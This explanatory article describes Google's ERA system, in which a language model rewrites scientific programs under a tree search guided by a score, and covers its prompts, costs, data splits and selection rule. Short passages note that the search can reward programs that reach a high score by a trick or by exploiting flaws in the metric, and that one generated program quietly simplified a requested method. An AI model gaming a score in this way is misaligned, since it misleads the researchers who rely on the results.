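# How Google's ERA system writes scientific software with language models and tree search

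## What ERA is and what kind of problem it solves

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) is a Google system that writes scientific software. A researcher supplies a problem and a formula that scores any answer. A large language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites the more promising programs, for several hundred to a few thousand rounds. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Nature*, 19 May 2026) describes the system and reports tests on problems from six fields.

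ERA takes over the routine work of writing scientific code and revising it by trial and error. For example, an epidemiologist might suspect that hospital admissions for COVID-19 follow last year's seasonal curve, shifted up or down by the trend of the past few weeks. No existing package does exactly that, so she writes code that loads the weekly counts, handles the missing ones, fits the curve, adds the trend and produces a forecast for every state. The forecasts turn out poor around Christmas. The idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or she may have averaged the trend over six weeks when three would have worked better. She has to edit and rerun the code to test each guess, and to try a different kind of model she has to rewrite most of the program.

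A developer of bioinformatics tools and disease forecasts writes in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025) that much of the time in this work goes on trying out ideas, debugging and slowly improving performance. Qian-Ze Zhu, a Harvard doctoral student who worked on ERA, estimates that coding one specific method might take a week, in *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research*, from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS).

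There is less systematic evidence that scientific programming is slow. In the peer review file for *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026), a referee objected that the paper offered no data for this claim. The authors replied by citing, among other work, a 2008 survey reported in *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (Hannay, Langtangen and colleagues, 2009). The survey collected 1,972 usable responses, and respondents spent about 30% of their working time developing software and another 40% using it. These figures show that programming takes up a lot of scientists' time, but not how much research is held up waiting for code, which is the stronger claim. The survey also recruited through mailing lists and magazine advertisements, so it probably drew people who program more than most scientists. Of the respondents, 96.9% called self-study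 important for learning to develop software, while 34.4% said the same of formal education.

The survey is also older than AI coding tools. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two German research organisations, in which 43.2% reported using AI to write code. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) reports that data on how scientists program with such tools are limited. Today, ERA should therefore often be compared with a scientist who already uses a chatbot, but nobody knows precisely how fast such scientists work.

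### Empirical software and scorable tasks

Dorfman and Brenner (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance*, use the term *empirical software* for programs written to maximize a measurable quality score. An epidemiologist's forecasting program is one example. No forecast is exactly right, so she can only try to reduce the error, whereas a payroll program either pays people what they are owed or has a bug. A *scorable task* is a problem for which a machine can compute how good any proposed program is.

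Her forecasting problem qualifies. One simple quality score for it is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|y_i - \hat{y}_i\right|$$

Here $y_i$ is the number of admissions that occurred, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast, and $n$ is the number of forecasts. If a program forecasts 100, 120 and 90 admissions and hospitals then record 110, 115 and 100, the misses are 10, 5 and 10 and the score is about 8.3. Lower is better. A computer can do this sum for any program that outputs forecasts, whether the program contains two lines of arithmetic or a neural network, and it needs no understanding of epidemics to do so. (Aygün and colleagues used this error for one of their tasks. For admissions they used a relative of it that also grades how well a forecast states its own uncertainty.)

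Now suppose she asks why admissions fell in one state but not in its neighbour. The cause could be vaccination, weather or a change in how hospitals report, and no formula can score how good each explanation is. She might substitute a task that can be scored, such as testing how well each explanation predicts admissions in other states. But a false explanation can still predict well, so she would have to judge for herself whether the new task still answers her question. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that inventing a score for an open-ended problem takes expertise and creativity, and that the user may have to revise it several times.

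This leaves much of the scientific work outside the system. When a referee pointed out that scoring remains the user's job, the authors agreed and conceded that their first manuscript had skipped over this step. Elsewhere in the peer review file, they say that much of scientific reasoning lies in getting to the right question, and that they do not think the tool covers all of it.

Another referee thought the two new terms were "window dressing" for a search through possible programs that starts from some knowledge of the field. The authors answered that the terms describe where the system applies. They said earlier research on program search mostly dealt with short, self-contained pieces of code, whereas ERA writes whole data-processing and machine-learning pipelines that depend on outside libraries and must run on large datasets. That is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't make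 the search method new. The authors say in the same replies that the algorithm is not their main contribution.

### From task to program and back

ERA writes code using a *language model*, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, including programs, to continue whatever text it is given. This input text is called the *prompt*. The model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a good program one time and a broken one the next. For the experiments in the *Nature* paper, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models at the time. They found that the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but not by enough to justify the cost.

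The epidemiologist would give ERA a description of the forecasting problem, the scoring formula and the data. She could add advice, such as a summary of a method from a paper. ERA puts all of this except the raw data into the prompt, usually with a simple starting program. The language model writes a new version of the program. ERA runs that version in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment where faulty code can do no harm, and computes the score.

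The program and its score together make up a *node*. A node always contains code, while research ideas go in the prompts. Every change happens in the code.

Next ERA chooses a program to rewrite. Suppose the starting program has an error of 12, and the model rewrites it twice, producing versions with errors of 9 and 13. ERA will often continue from the version with the lower error. But suppose four further rewrites of that version all have errors of 9 or more. The version with an error of 13 has not yet been rewritten, and it may contain a better idea that is poorly implemented. ERA can return to it at any point because it keeps every program it has tried as a node in a *search tree*, linked to the program it came from. To choose a node, ERA uses the PUCT rule, a formula adapted from game-playing programs that weighs a node's standing against how rarely the search has visited it.

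The system then puts the chosen program in a new prompt, along with its results and output logs, and the model tries to improve it. In the authors' experience, the best score usually stops improving between 300 and 1,000 nodes, though they let some searches run longer. Dorfman and Brenner say the system cuts the time needed to explore a set of ideas from months to hours or days.

At the end, she gets ordinary Python code and the tree of attempts that led to it. She should read the code, because a search that rewards only a high score will also reward a program that earns it by a trick. The researchers say a human must examine the winning code and check that it deserves its score. They say they did this for the examples in the paper, and that it took time, though far less than inventing the methods would have.

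### Training, validation and held-out test data

A forecasting program contains adjustable numbers, such as the weight it gives to the recent trend. It sets them using past records, called its *training data*. Grading the program on the same records wouldn't show how well it forecasts, because a program that only stored last winter's admissions would get a perfect score without being able to predict next winter's.

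The usual remedy is to grade each program on records it did not train on. This is enough for one program but not for a thousand, because the search keeps the programs that score best, and some of those were lucky. If 1,000 programs were equally good and their measured scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the top score would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. ERA's programs are derived from one another, so this exact figure doesn't apply, but the best score is still biased upward, and the bias grows with the length of the search.

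Careful experiments therefore set aside more data. A *validation set* is used to choose among finished programs. A *held-out test set* is used only for the final measurement, after all choices have been made. The ERA paper's use of these labels varies somewhat from task to task. In the zebrafish experiment, for example, the data labeled the validation set also guided the search while it was running. It helps to check which data influenced the choice of program for each result.

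| Task | Data that influenced the choice of program | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|
| Merging single-cell gene data | 20,000 cells to train programs and score them during a search; another 20,000 to choose among three repeat searches | Six other datasets |
| Forecasting COVID-19 admissions | Forecasts from six weekly dates | Forecasts from the next three weekly dates |
| Predicting zebrafish neurons | 10% of the recording under each visual condition, after training on 70% | The remaining 20% |
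| Computing hard integrals | 19 integrals | 19 other integrals |

The gene-data design is the strictest of these, since the final test uses different datasets from the one that guided the search. In the zebrafish task, all three portions come from a single two-hour recording of one animal, so a good result there is little evidence that the program would work on a second fish. The authors told the referees that they kept test scores separate from the process that was improving the code. This guards against a program tuned to the test, but it doesn't help if the score itself rewards the wrong thing.

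### Who built it, and when

ERA is mostly the work of Google employees. Michael Brenner, who holds posts at Harvard and Google Research, led the project with Shibl Mourad of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, credit Eser Aygün, Gheorghe Comanici and Mourad with leading work on the algorithm. The ERA paper has 42 authors, all of whom list a Google affiliation. Some also list a university (Harvard, MIT, McGill or Caltech), and according to Harvard SEAS, three of Brenner's doctoral students took part as Google student researchers. The academics on the paper therefore worked on the project and don't provide an outside check on it.

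The team first developed ERA on competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions from a shared dataset. Part of the team spent about six months improving ERA's scores on 16 past competitions, and based the main design decisions on what raised those scores. They then applied the same configuration to scientific problems.

Google released a preprint about the then-unnamed system on 9 September 2025. *Nature*'s referees reviewed the paper twice. In the second round, one still recommended against publication, arguing that the paper had little evidence that the system "solves scientific problems" and could not support its claim to the state of the art in time-series forecasting. Brenner sent the final replies on 30 April 2026. He withdrew the forecasting claim and toned down other wording, changing "superhuman" performance to "expert-level".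 He also told the editor that Google had settled on the name ERA. *Nature* published the paper on 19 May, the same day Google announced Computational Discovery, a tool for outside scientists that was built partly with ERA.

The six benchmark fields are genomics, public health, satellite image analysis, neuroscience, time-series forecasting and numerical analysis. The team looked for areas where methods had recently improved slowly, the problem mattered to current science, and at least one co-author had a use for the answer. A referee observed that five of the six tasks are predictive modelling and that only the numerical analysis task, which is to compute integrals, comes close to being a different kind of problem. The team had tuned the system on Kaggle competitions, which are also predictive modelling, so most of the scientific tests resemble the problems used for tuning.

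## How one program is written, run and scored

The pseudocode in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* puts rewriting, running and scoring a program into one function, GenerateAndExecute. A referee objected that the function's contents were unclear, and the authors then expanded their description and released some code. Achuan-2 hosts a copy of that code as *ERA*, which divides the work between two functions that users have to supply. One prompts the model with the problem and a past solution, and the other runs the result and scores it.

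### What the prompt contains

The supplement to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* prints the prompt for a Kaggle competition on predicting machine failures. The prompt opens with a request for Python code and the words "Use any model you like." It then gives the competition's name and its metric, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen machine that failed a higher risk than a randomly chosen machine that did not. The rest of the prompt consists of the required format for the output file, a few lines from each data file to show the column names and the kinds of values, and a request for complete code that writes the output. The program reads the full dataset from disk when it runs.

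This text stays the same from step to step. ERA adds the program it has chosen to rewrite, called the parent, along with the parent's score and output logs. A log holds whatever the program printed while it ran, such as a warning or the error after each round of training. It may show where the parent went wrong, which the score does not.

For the task of merging single-cell gene data, the prompt also included the code for reading the data and computing the metrics. With the metric code, the model can write programs aimed directly at raising the score. It can also find flaws in the metric more easily, which is another reason for a scientist to read the winning program.

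### A function with a fixed shape

In the Kaggle task the model writes a whole program. For COVID-19 admissions it writes a single function, `fit_and_predict_fn`, which the researchers' own code then calls. The function has four inputs: the training records, the admissions that go with them, the records to forecast from, and a set of options. It has to return the forecasts. The starting version in the prompt returns the average of past admissions every time. (As printed, it also uses the numerical library numpy without importing it, so it would crash unless the surrounding code supplied numpy.)

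The function's inputs and outputs are fixed, so the same scoring code can test every candidate, whether it contains a seasonal average or a neural network. The inputs exclude the admissions to be forecast, so the program has no access to the answers.

The model supplies a list of options next to the function. The researchers' code compares them by cross-validation, which means training a method on one part of the data, testing it on another, and repeating this with different parts. The code uses the results to choose among the options, and the prompt forbids cross-validation inside the function itself. For example, the model might write one forecasting method and list three settings for how many past weeks to use. The scoring code would try all three and report on each, so one call to the language model can produce several experiments.

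The printed COVID template does not describe the data or the score, so the team presumably used a fuller version. The referees' complaints about the released code included missing prompt details.

### Running the program, and what happens when it fails

The sandbox runs on an ordinary processor for three of the six scientific tasks and on a machine with an Nvidia T4, a modest graphics chip from 2018, for the other three. It loads the data, runs the candidate program, computes the score and keeps the logs. For the Kaggle competitions, the team submitted the output to Kaggle to get the scores.

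Many candidates never get a valid score. In the supplement's full search tree for the satellite-image task, many nodes have a score of minus infinity. This must mark a failed run, because the task's metric measures the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting these labels gives 34 failures among the first 100 rewrites and about 30 among those numbered 901 to 1,000. So the model was still breaking the program about as often at the end of the search, when the parents were good programs, as at the beginning.

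A failed program uses up one model call and some sandbox time. The scorer ranks it below every working program, and the search continues from other nodes. A rewrite that breaks the program leaves the version it came from intact, which is a large part of why ERA can use a fairly cheap model.

A program that passes during the search can still run out of memory on larger data. In the gene task, the search scored programs on 20,000 cells. A table of distances between all pairs of those cells would have 400 million entries and, at eight bytes each, take up about 3.2 gigabytes. The six datasets in the final test average about 291,000 cells, for which the same table would need roughly 680 gigabytes. A comment in the best program for this task describes its settings as suitable for up to about 300,000 cells, which suggests that the prompt included the size of the final data. Human-written software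 can also run out of memory, as the published method mnnCorrect did on all six datasets when the team tried to run a tuned version.

The researchers also prevented some crashes by replacing missing values in the COVID records with zeros. This is a crude fix, because a week in which a state reported nothing is recorded as having no admissions, and a program may learn from that false number.

### Ideas stay in the prompt

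The model changes only code, so a search can improve a program while the research idea in the prompt stays the same. In the satellite-image search, for example, rewrite 49 replaced one part of a neural network with a stronger one and raised the best score from 0.735 to 0.756, with no change to the prompt's description of the task.

To try a seasonal method and a method based on how fast the virus spreads, the epidemiologist from the previous section describes each in its own prompt and runs a separate search for each. The ERA researchers also explored different ideas by running searches with different prompts.

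The score measures only the quality of a program's output, not whether the program follows the idea in the prompt. In one COVID search, the prompt described a method with several stages, but the team read the resulting code and found that the program had replaced one stage with something simpler. A good score is therefore evidence for the program, and only indirectly for the idea in the prompt.

### Why the same prompt gives different programs

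A language model writes one *token*, a word or a piece of one, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, given the epidemiologist's prompt, the model starts with a seasonal average 60% of the time and with a neural network 40% of the time. Two calls with the same prompt would then start differently 48% of the time. Programs that start the same way can still differ later, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

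The same prompt can therefore produce many different programs, with different scores, and each call to the language model samples one of them. One bad rewrite is weak evidence that the parent program wasn't worth rewriting. ERA can return to the same parent later and sample another rewrite.

Luck also affects whole searches. In the peer review file for *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, the authors say scores vary by around 5% from one run to the next.

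Running a program can also involve randomness. A neural network usually starts training from random numbers, so the same code may score a little differently each time. To allow for this, the team ran each method three times in its final comparison on zebrafish neurons. But the search described in the pseudocode runs each new program only once, so one program may outscore another by luck.

### What a search costs

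The first manuscript had no figures for computing costs, and three referees asked for them. One pointed out that researchers who evolve programs normally report the number of programs tested, the hardware, the running time and the money spent. The authors added a table of averages per node for representative searches:

| Task | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in reply | Minutes to run | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
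| Merging single-cell gene data | 16,171 | 4,183 | 8.0 | T4 graphics chip |
| Forecasting COVID-19 admissions | 9,607 | 3,392 | 1.2 | Ordinary processor |
| Forecasting general time series | 15,828 | 9,308 | 53.3 | Ordinary processor |
| Computing hard integrals | 224,415 | 6,074 | 1.5 | Ordinary processor |
| Labelling satellite images | 7,186 | 3,172 | 16.4 | T4 graphics chip |
| Predicting zebrafish neurons | 16,809 | 8,036 | 192.2 | T4 graphics chip |

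The prompt figure for integrals is misleadingly high, according to the paper, because the count includes tokens for the images in that prompt. The other tasks each use about 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per node in total. Running time varies far more. A zebrafish program takes 160 times as long as a COVID program, mainly because it has to train a neural network on the activity of 71,721 neurons.

The search for the gene task used 500 nodes at about 20,400 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens in total. At 8 minutes per program, running them all takes about 67 machine-hours. Each experiment reportedly took roughly seven hours, so if an experiment means one search, about ten programs must have been running at once. The published pseudocode waits for each score before it picks the next program, but a system running ten programs in parallel has to make some of its choices before the latest scores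 are in.

A COVID search used 2,000 nodes at about 13,000 tokens each, or about 26 million tokens in total. It took only 40 machine-hours because each program runs quickly.

The authors give no prices, but Google publishes what it charges outside customers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the main experiments, it charges $0.30 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million tokens of output. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rates are $1.25 and $10.00 for prompts of this size. If both models used the same number of tokens, the two searches would cost:

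| | Gene data | COVID-19 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 500 | 2,000 |
| Tokens | 10.2 million | 26.0 million |
| Machine time | 67 hours | 40 hours |
| Tokens at the Flash price | $8 | $23 |
| Tokens at the Pro price | $31 | $92 |

These figures may be too low. Google also bills for the "thinking" tokens that a model produces while working out an answer, and the paper does not specify whether its counts include them.

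One search is still cheap, but the full studies required many. The team tested 87 gene-data methods, each with at least one search, so that study would take at least $670 of tokens at list price and 5,800 hours on T4 chips to run the programs. The main COVID study covered a season with 14 separate searches, which would cost about $320 and take 560 machine-hours, before any repeats. These estimates don't include the six months that part of the team spent tuning the system on Kaggle competitions.

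Whether machine time or tokens cost more depends on the task. In the gene search, machine time costs more if a T4 costs more than about 11 cents an hour. In the COVID search, an ordinary processor would have to cost more than 57 cents an hour for machine time to cost more, so tokens could easily be the bigger expense. For zebrafish neurons, machine time is clearly the bigger expense, because the tokens for one node cost about 2.5 cents and the program then runs on a graphics chip for more than three hours.

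According to the ERA paper, the finished zebrafish program trains in under two hours on one T4, while the best earlier model, which works on video of the brain, took 36 hours on 16 A100s, a much faster Nvidia chip. These training times leave out the search that found the program. In the search plotted in the paper, the best program was number 775, and at the average running time, 775 programs take about 2,480 hours on a single T4, or more than three months. The comparison is still fair for someone who only wants to retrain the finished program, but it doesn't show that finding the program took little computing. The designers of the video model must also have run trials that the 36 hours leave out.

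### Why the team used the cheaper model

Google's prices help to explain why the team passed over the slightly better Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro costs about four times as much per token, so the same token budget buys about four rewrites from Flash for each one from Pro. Since a search keeps the good rewrites and can ignore the bad ones, four cheap attempts may well beat one better attempt. The paper doesn't give scores for the two models side by side, so readers can't check this trade-off for themselves. (A separate comparison, with shorter searches, did include newer and stronger models.)

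The argument is convincing for COVID, where programs run in about a minute and tokens make up much of the cost. It is weaker for zebrafish neurons, where a node already takes over three hours of chip time and moving from Flash to Pro would add about 8 cents. Pro could save money overall if it needed even slightly fewer attempts to reach the same score.

The team did use Pro to summarise the papers describing existing gene-data methods, a job needed only once per method. They then put the summaries in the prompts for Flash.

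The authors also saw an advantage in using an older model. When a referee asked them to update their time-series results, they replied that newer Gemini models might have been trained on the benchmark's data or published solutions. Such a model could score well by reproducing a memorized answer, so its score would be weak evidence about the search. They said that with Gemini 2.5 Flash they could make sure the model had not been trained on the test data.

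## How the tree search picks the next program to rewrite

Each call to the language model rewrites one existing program, and late in a search ERA may have a thousand programs to choose from. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* gives pseudocode for the selection rule in Algorithm 1. Working through the rule by hand reveals some behaviour that the paper doesn't describe.

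### Algorithm 1, line by line

The algorithm keeps a visit count for every program. The term comes from game-playing software, where it records how often a search has passed through a position. The steps are:

1. Put the starting program, the *root*, in the tree $T$ and set its visit count to 1.
2. Add up the visit counts of all programs in the tree. The total is $N_{\text{total}}$.
3. Compute the PUCT value (below) of every program and select the program with the highest.
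4. Have the language model rewrite the selected program, then run and score the result.
5. Add the new program to the tree with a visit count of 1.
6. Add 1 to the visit count of each of its ancestors: its parent, its parent's parent and so on up to the root.
7. Go back to step 2. When the budget runs out, return the program with the best score.

The value in step 3, for a program $u$, is

$$\text{PUCT}(u) = \text{RankScore}_T(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + V(u)}$$

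Here $|T|$ is the number of programs in the tree, and $V(u)$ is the visit count of $u$, which equals one plus the number of programs descended from it. The first term is high for programs that score well. The second is the bonus for programs the search has rarely visited, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

The 2025 preprint of *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* defines the rank score as

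$$\text{RankScore}_T(u) = \frac{\text{Rank}_T(u) - 1}{|T| - 1}$$

where the worst program has rank 1 and the best has rank $|T|$. The worst program therefore gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others are evenly spaced between them. (When the root is alone in the tree, it gets 1.)

With $c = 0$, ERA would always rewrite the best program so far. With a very large $c$, it would always rewrite the best program it had not yet rewritten. In the *Peer Review File*, the authors say they spent some time tuning $c$ on the Kaggle competitions, settled on 1 and used it throughout. They don't report scores for other values, so readers can't tell how much the choice matters. A referee asked what would have happened if ERA had always rewritten the best program, or always the newest, and suggested that the answer might be in the saved search trees. The authors called this a good point but did not do the analysis.

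### Why the rule uses ranks

The rule uses ranks instead of raw quality scores because the scores come in very different units. Scores from repeated searches typically differ by about 0.01 on the gene-data task and by about 1 on an influenza-forecasting task. If the rule added a bonus of 0.07 to the raw score, the bonus would be seven times the typical difference on the gene task, and quality would have little effect on the choice. On the influenza task, the same bonus would be too small to matter much. The team would have had to retune $c$ for every problem. Ranks always run from 0 to 1, so one value of $c$ can work for all problems, and crashed programs rank last.

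The drawback is that ranks don't reflect how much better one program is than another. The best program gets the same rank score whether it is slightly better than the others or twice as good as anything before it. ERA may therefore move on from a real breakthrough as quickly as from a program that scored well by luck.

### A worked example

Suppose ERA starts from program A, which scores 0.60 on a task where higher is better, and launches two rewrites of A at the same time. The rewrites, B and C, score 0.70 and 0.66. ERA then rewrites B and gets D, which scores 0.64. The tree now holds four programs with eight visits in total, so each program's bonus is about 0.707 ($\sqrt{8}/4$) divided by one plus its visit count.

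| Program | Score | Visits | Rank score | Bonus | PUCT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (root) | 0.60 | 4 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| B (from A) | 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 0.236 | 1.236 |
| C (from A) | 0.66 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.354 | 1.020 |
| D (from B) | 0.64 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.354 | 0.687 |

B wins, so ERA rewrites it again. Suppose that this rewrite and the next two all score below A:

| Further rewrites of B | Value of B | Value of C | ERA rewrites next |
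|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.236 | 1.020 | B |
| 1 | 1.166 | 1.082 | B |
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.112 | B |
| 3 | 1.098 | 1.128 | C |

After the third failure, ERA backtracks to C, mainly because the failed programs ranked below it, which raised its rank score from 0.667 to 0.833, while B's was already at the maximum. C's bonus fell from 0.354 to 0.295 during these attempts, but B's fell faster because each new rewrite added a visit to B.

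Suppose instead that the three rewrites of B had scored 0.67, 0.68 and 0.69. ERA would still have left B after the same number of attempts, but it would have moved to the child of B that scored 0.69, and C would have dropped to fifth place. So the search switches branches only when another branch holds the strongest alternative.

If a rewrite sets a new record, ERA always rewrites that program next, because it has the highest rank and no other program has a larger bonus. As long as every rewrite is an improvement, each new program is a rewrite of the one before it.

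### Programs that ERA never rewrites again

The formula also means that once any descendant of a program outscores it, ERA never selects that program again. An ancestor's visit count includes all the visits to its descendant plus at least one more, so the ancestor always has the smaller bonus. Once outscored, it also has the lower rank, and because recorded scores don't change, the descendant will beat it in every later round. In the example, ERA has had no chance of selecting A since B scored 0.70.

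Under Algorithm 1, the search can only return to a program if none of its descendants have beaten it. The paper says the search can branch from "any historical node", which is true in the sense that every program enters the comparison.

This restriction often does little harm, since a better rewrite usually keeps much of its parent's code. It matters more near the root of the tree. Suppose an epidemiologist's starting program forecasts a plain average, and the first rewrite to beat it is a seasonal model. ERA will not rewrite the average again, even though the language model might produce a neural network on another try. It could still arrive at a neural network, but only by rewriting the seasonal model or some other surviving program. This is a good reason to run separate searches for separate ideas, as the team did. ERA can also drop a program by chance, if a child that is no better than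 its parent happens to score higher.

### Several programs at once

B and C can both be children of A only because ERA started the two rewrites at the same time. Under the pseudocode, which handles one program at a time, the first rewrite would have scored higher than A, and the search would have moved on from A before making the second.

The running times of the gene-data searches already suggested that Google's system runs several programs at once. The *Peer Review File* contains another clue. A referee noticed that the tree plotted for a COVID-19 search had eight starting points instead of one, and wondered whether the search had begun from the eight existing forecasting methods that the team was replicating. The authors replied that the plot leaves out the root, so the eight programs must be the root's children. If ERA had followed Algorithm 1 one program at a time, the root would have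 had an eighth child only if nothing descended from the first seven had beaten it. The starting program printed for this task forecasts the average of past admissions, which should be easy to beat. More likely, ERA launched a batch of rewrites when the root was the only program available.

The paper doesn't explain how the system chooses parents while other programs are still running. If ten workers followed Algorithm 1 as written and requested a parent at the same moment, they would all get the same one, because the rule contains no randomness and visit counts change only after a program has finished. Game-playing programs commonly avoid this problem by counting a visit as soon as a worker starts. In the worked example, with four programs in the tree, this change would send the first four workers to B and the fifth to C.

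The released code doesn't settle the matter. The documentation in Achuan-2's copy describes the code as an implementation of Algorithm 1 that expands the tree one node at a time. Anyone who used it unchanged would wait far longer for a gene-data search than the team did. (The first manuscript did contain the phrase "three in parallel", which puzzled a referee. The authors explained that it meant three independent searches, run to see how much the results varied.)

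### How the bonus fades

The bonus shrinks as the tree grows, and the visit counts show how fast. Call the number of rewrites between a program and the root its *depth*, $d_u$. Each program adds one visit to its own count and one to the count of each of its $d_u$ ancestors. Summing over the tree gives

$$N_{\text{total}} = \sum_{u \in T} (d_u + 1) = |T|\,(\bar{d} + 1)$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average depth. In the four-program tree above, the depths are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1, and the formula gives $4 \times 2 = 8$ visits, as before.

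A program that ERA has never rewritten has a visit count of 1. With $c = 1$, its bonus is therefore

$$\frac{1}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{|T|\,(\bar{d}+1)}}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\bar{d}+1}{|T|}}$$

At 500 nodes and an average depth of 9, this comes to about 0.07. The depth is an assumption, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. A depth of 4 gives 0.05 and a depth of 19 gives 0.10.

The best program in the tree always has a PUCT value above 1. A program can therefore win only if its bonus more than makes up for its lower rank score, and no program has a larger bonus than one that ERA has never rewritten. This puts a limit on how far down the ranking ERA can reach. At an average depth of 9, the limits are:

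| Nodes in the tree | Largest bonus | Places below the best that ERA can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.158 | 15 |
| 500 | 0.071 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 0.035 | 70 |

When the tree has 500 nodes, ERA chooses among about the top 7% of its programs. If 30% of the programs have crashed, this is about the top 10% of those that work. A promising method with a poor first implementation will usually rank too low for ERA to choose it for rewriting.

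ERA still explores late in the search. The number of programs ranked high enough to be picked keeps growing, roughly as half the square root of the total visits, although they make up a shrinking share of the tree. ERA also spreads its rewrites among them more evenly than it does early on. In the worked example, B got four rewrites before C got one. At 500 nodes, neighbouring ranks differ by only 0.002, so ERA moves to the runner-up after a single unsuccessful rewrite of the best program. If ERA had not yet rewritten the programs just below the best, about eleven of them would each get a turn before the best program got its second.

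This may not produce much variety, because many of those programs could be near-copies of the same winning program. The rule has no term that measures how different two programs are, and it gives a new program the full bonus even if its branch already contains hundreds of others.

A referee suggested that the search might be "in some sense" complete, meaning that it would sample every potentially optimal program if it ran forever. The selection rule doesn't guarantee this, because it can pass over a low-ranked program indefinitely. The search could still be complete if the language model can, in principle, write any program from any parent, but then asking the model for independent programs forever would be complete too.

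### AlphaZero and other search methods

ERA's rule comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. PUCT stands for "predictor plus upper confidence bound applied to trees". PyTorch's *torchrl.modules.mcts.PUCTScore*, a page of documentation for a machine-learning library, gives the usual form of the rule for a possible move $a$:

$$\frac{W(a)}{V(a)} + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1 + V(a)}$$

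$W(a)$ is the total reward from earlier visits to the move, so the first term is the average reward. $P(a)$ is the *prior*, a neural network's advance estimate of how promising the move is, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the current position only.

ERA picks the next program to rewrite by comparing all the programs in the tree directly. AlphaZero instead starts each round at the root, the current position in the game, and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value until it reaches a position it has not examined. This works because a chess position has a few dozen legal moves and AlphaZero can list them all. Nobody can list every possible rewrite of a program, so ERA can never try them all before moving down the tree.

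ERA has no learned prior either. It gives every program the same $P = 1/|T|$, and each rewrite adds another program, so $P$ shrinks as the search runs and the bonus usually shrinks with it. In a game, the number of moves at a position is fixed, so the bonus of an untried move keeps growing. With a prior of 0.05, it grows from 0.5 after 100 visits to the position to 5 after 10,000, and the search must eventually try the move.

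ERA and AlphaZero also judge quality differently. Many older game programs estimated a position's value by playing random moves to the end of the game, and AlphaZero uses a neural network's estimate instead. ERA can run the program and measure its score. Algorithm 1 passes only visit counts up the tree and judges each program by its own rank, so a good program keeps its rank score when its rewrites crash. The paper's prose, however, mentions computing "mean values using the tree", which would resemble AlphaZero's averages.

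The authors consider ERA closer to an algorithm called Flat UCB. An *upper confidence bound*, or UCB, is a way of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts: play the machine whose average so far, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is highest. Flat UCB treats all the endpoints of a tree as slot machines and chooses among them directly, without descending from the root. ERA also chooses directly, but it scores each program only once instead of averaging repeated plays, and each choice adds a new program to the options. Flat UCB's mathematical guarantees therefore don't automatically apply to ERA, and the ERA paper doesn't provide any.

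One referee couldn't tell from the first manuscript whether the method was a beam search or an evolution strategy. A *beam search* keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each depth and discards the rest. In the worked example, a beam search that kept only one candidate would have dropped C as soon as B scored higher, and it couldn't have returned to C however often B's descendants failed. A *(1+λ) evolution strategy* makes λ variants of one parent and keeps the best among the parent and its variants. It would have kept rewriting B through all the failures.

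The authors added a passage to the paper that distinguishes ERA from both methods on the grounds that they throw programs away. Storing everything is cheap, though, and the important question is which stored programs the rule can still select. A program that loses its place to a better descendant has much the same fate in ERA as a beaten parent in an evolution strategy. The real difference is that ERA keeps many such lines of descent open at once and moves between them. (FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two earlier code-writing systems from Google DeepMind, use more elaborate forms of evolution.)

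### Breakthrough plots and saturation

The team tracks each search with a *breakthrough plot*, which shows the best score so far against the number of nodes. The line stays flat until a rewrite beats that score, then rises. A green dot marks each abrupt jump, and a label describes the code change. For every node, the project's website also provides the exact changes from its parent's code and a summary written by a language model.

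A scientist can use the labels to decide where to look, but they don't prove what caused a jump, since one rewrite can change several things at once. For the best gene-data program, the label points to a step that uses ComBat, an older method for removing differences between laboratories. The researchers then tested the program with and without that step and confirmed that the step was critical.

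On the Kaggle competitions and all six scientific tasks, the best score leveled off, usually at 300 to 1,000 nodes, so most searches were limited to about that many. In the plot for hard integrals, the jumps in the best score also get smaller as the search goes on.

A flattening curve is weak evidence that the search is working, because independent draws would produce a similar curve. If ERA did no search and drew 1,000 independent programs from a source that never improved, on average about 7.5 of them would set a record (counting the first), with 5.2 in the first 100 draws and 2.3 in the remaining 900. Showing that the search works requires evidence that later records build on earlier ones, and the labels and code differences are more useful for checking this than the shape of the curve.

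Scores can improve again after a flat stretch. In the gene-data search, the ComBat step first appeared at attempt 429 of 500, so a limit of 300 nodes would have missed it. The team doesn't report whether a longer search would have found further improvements.

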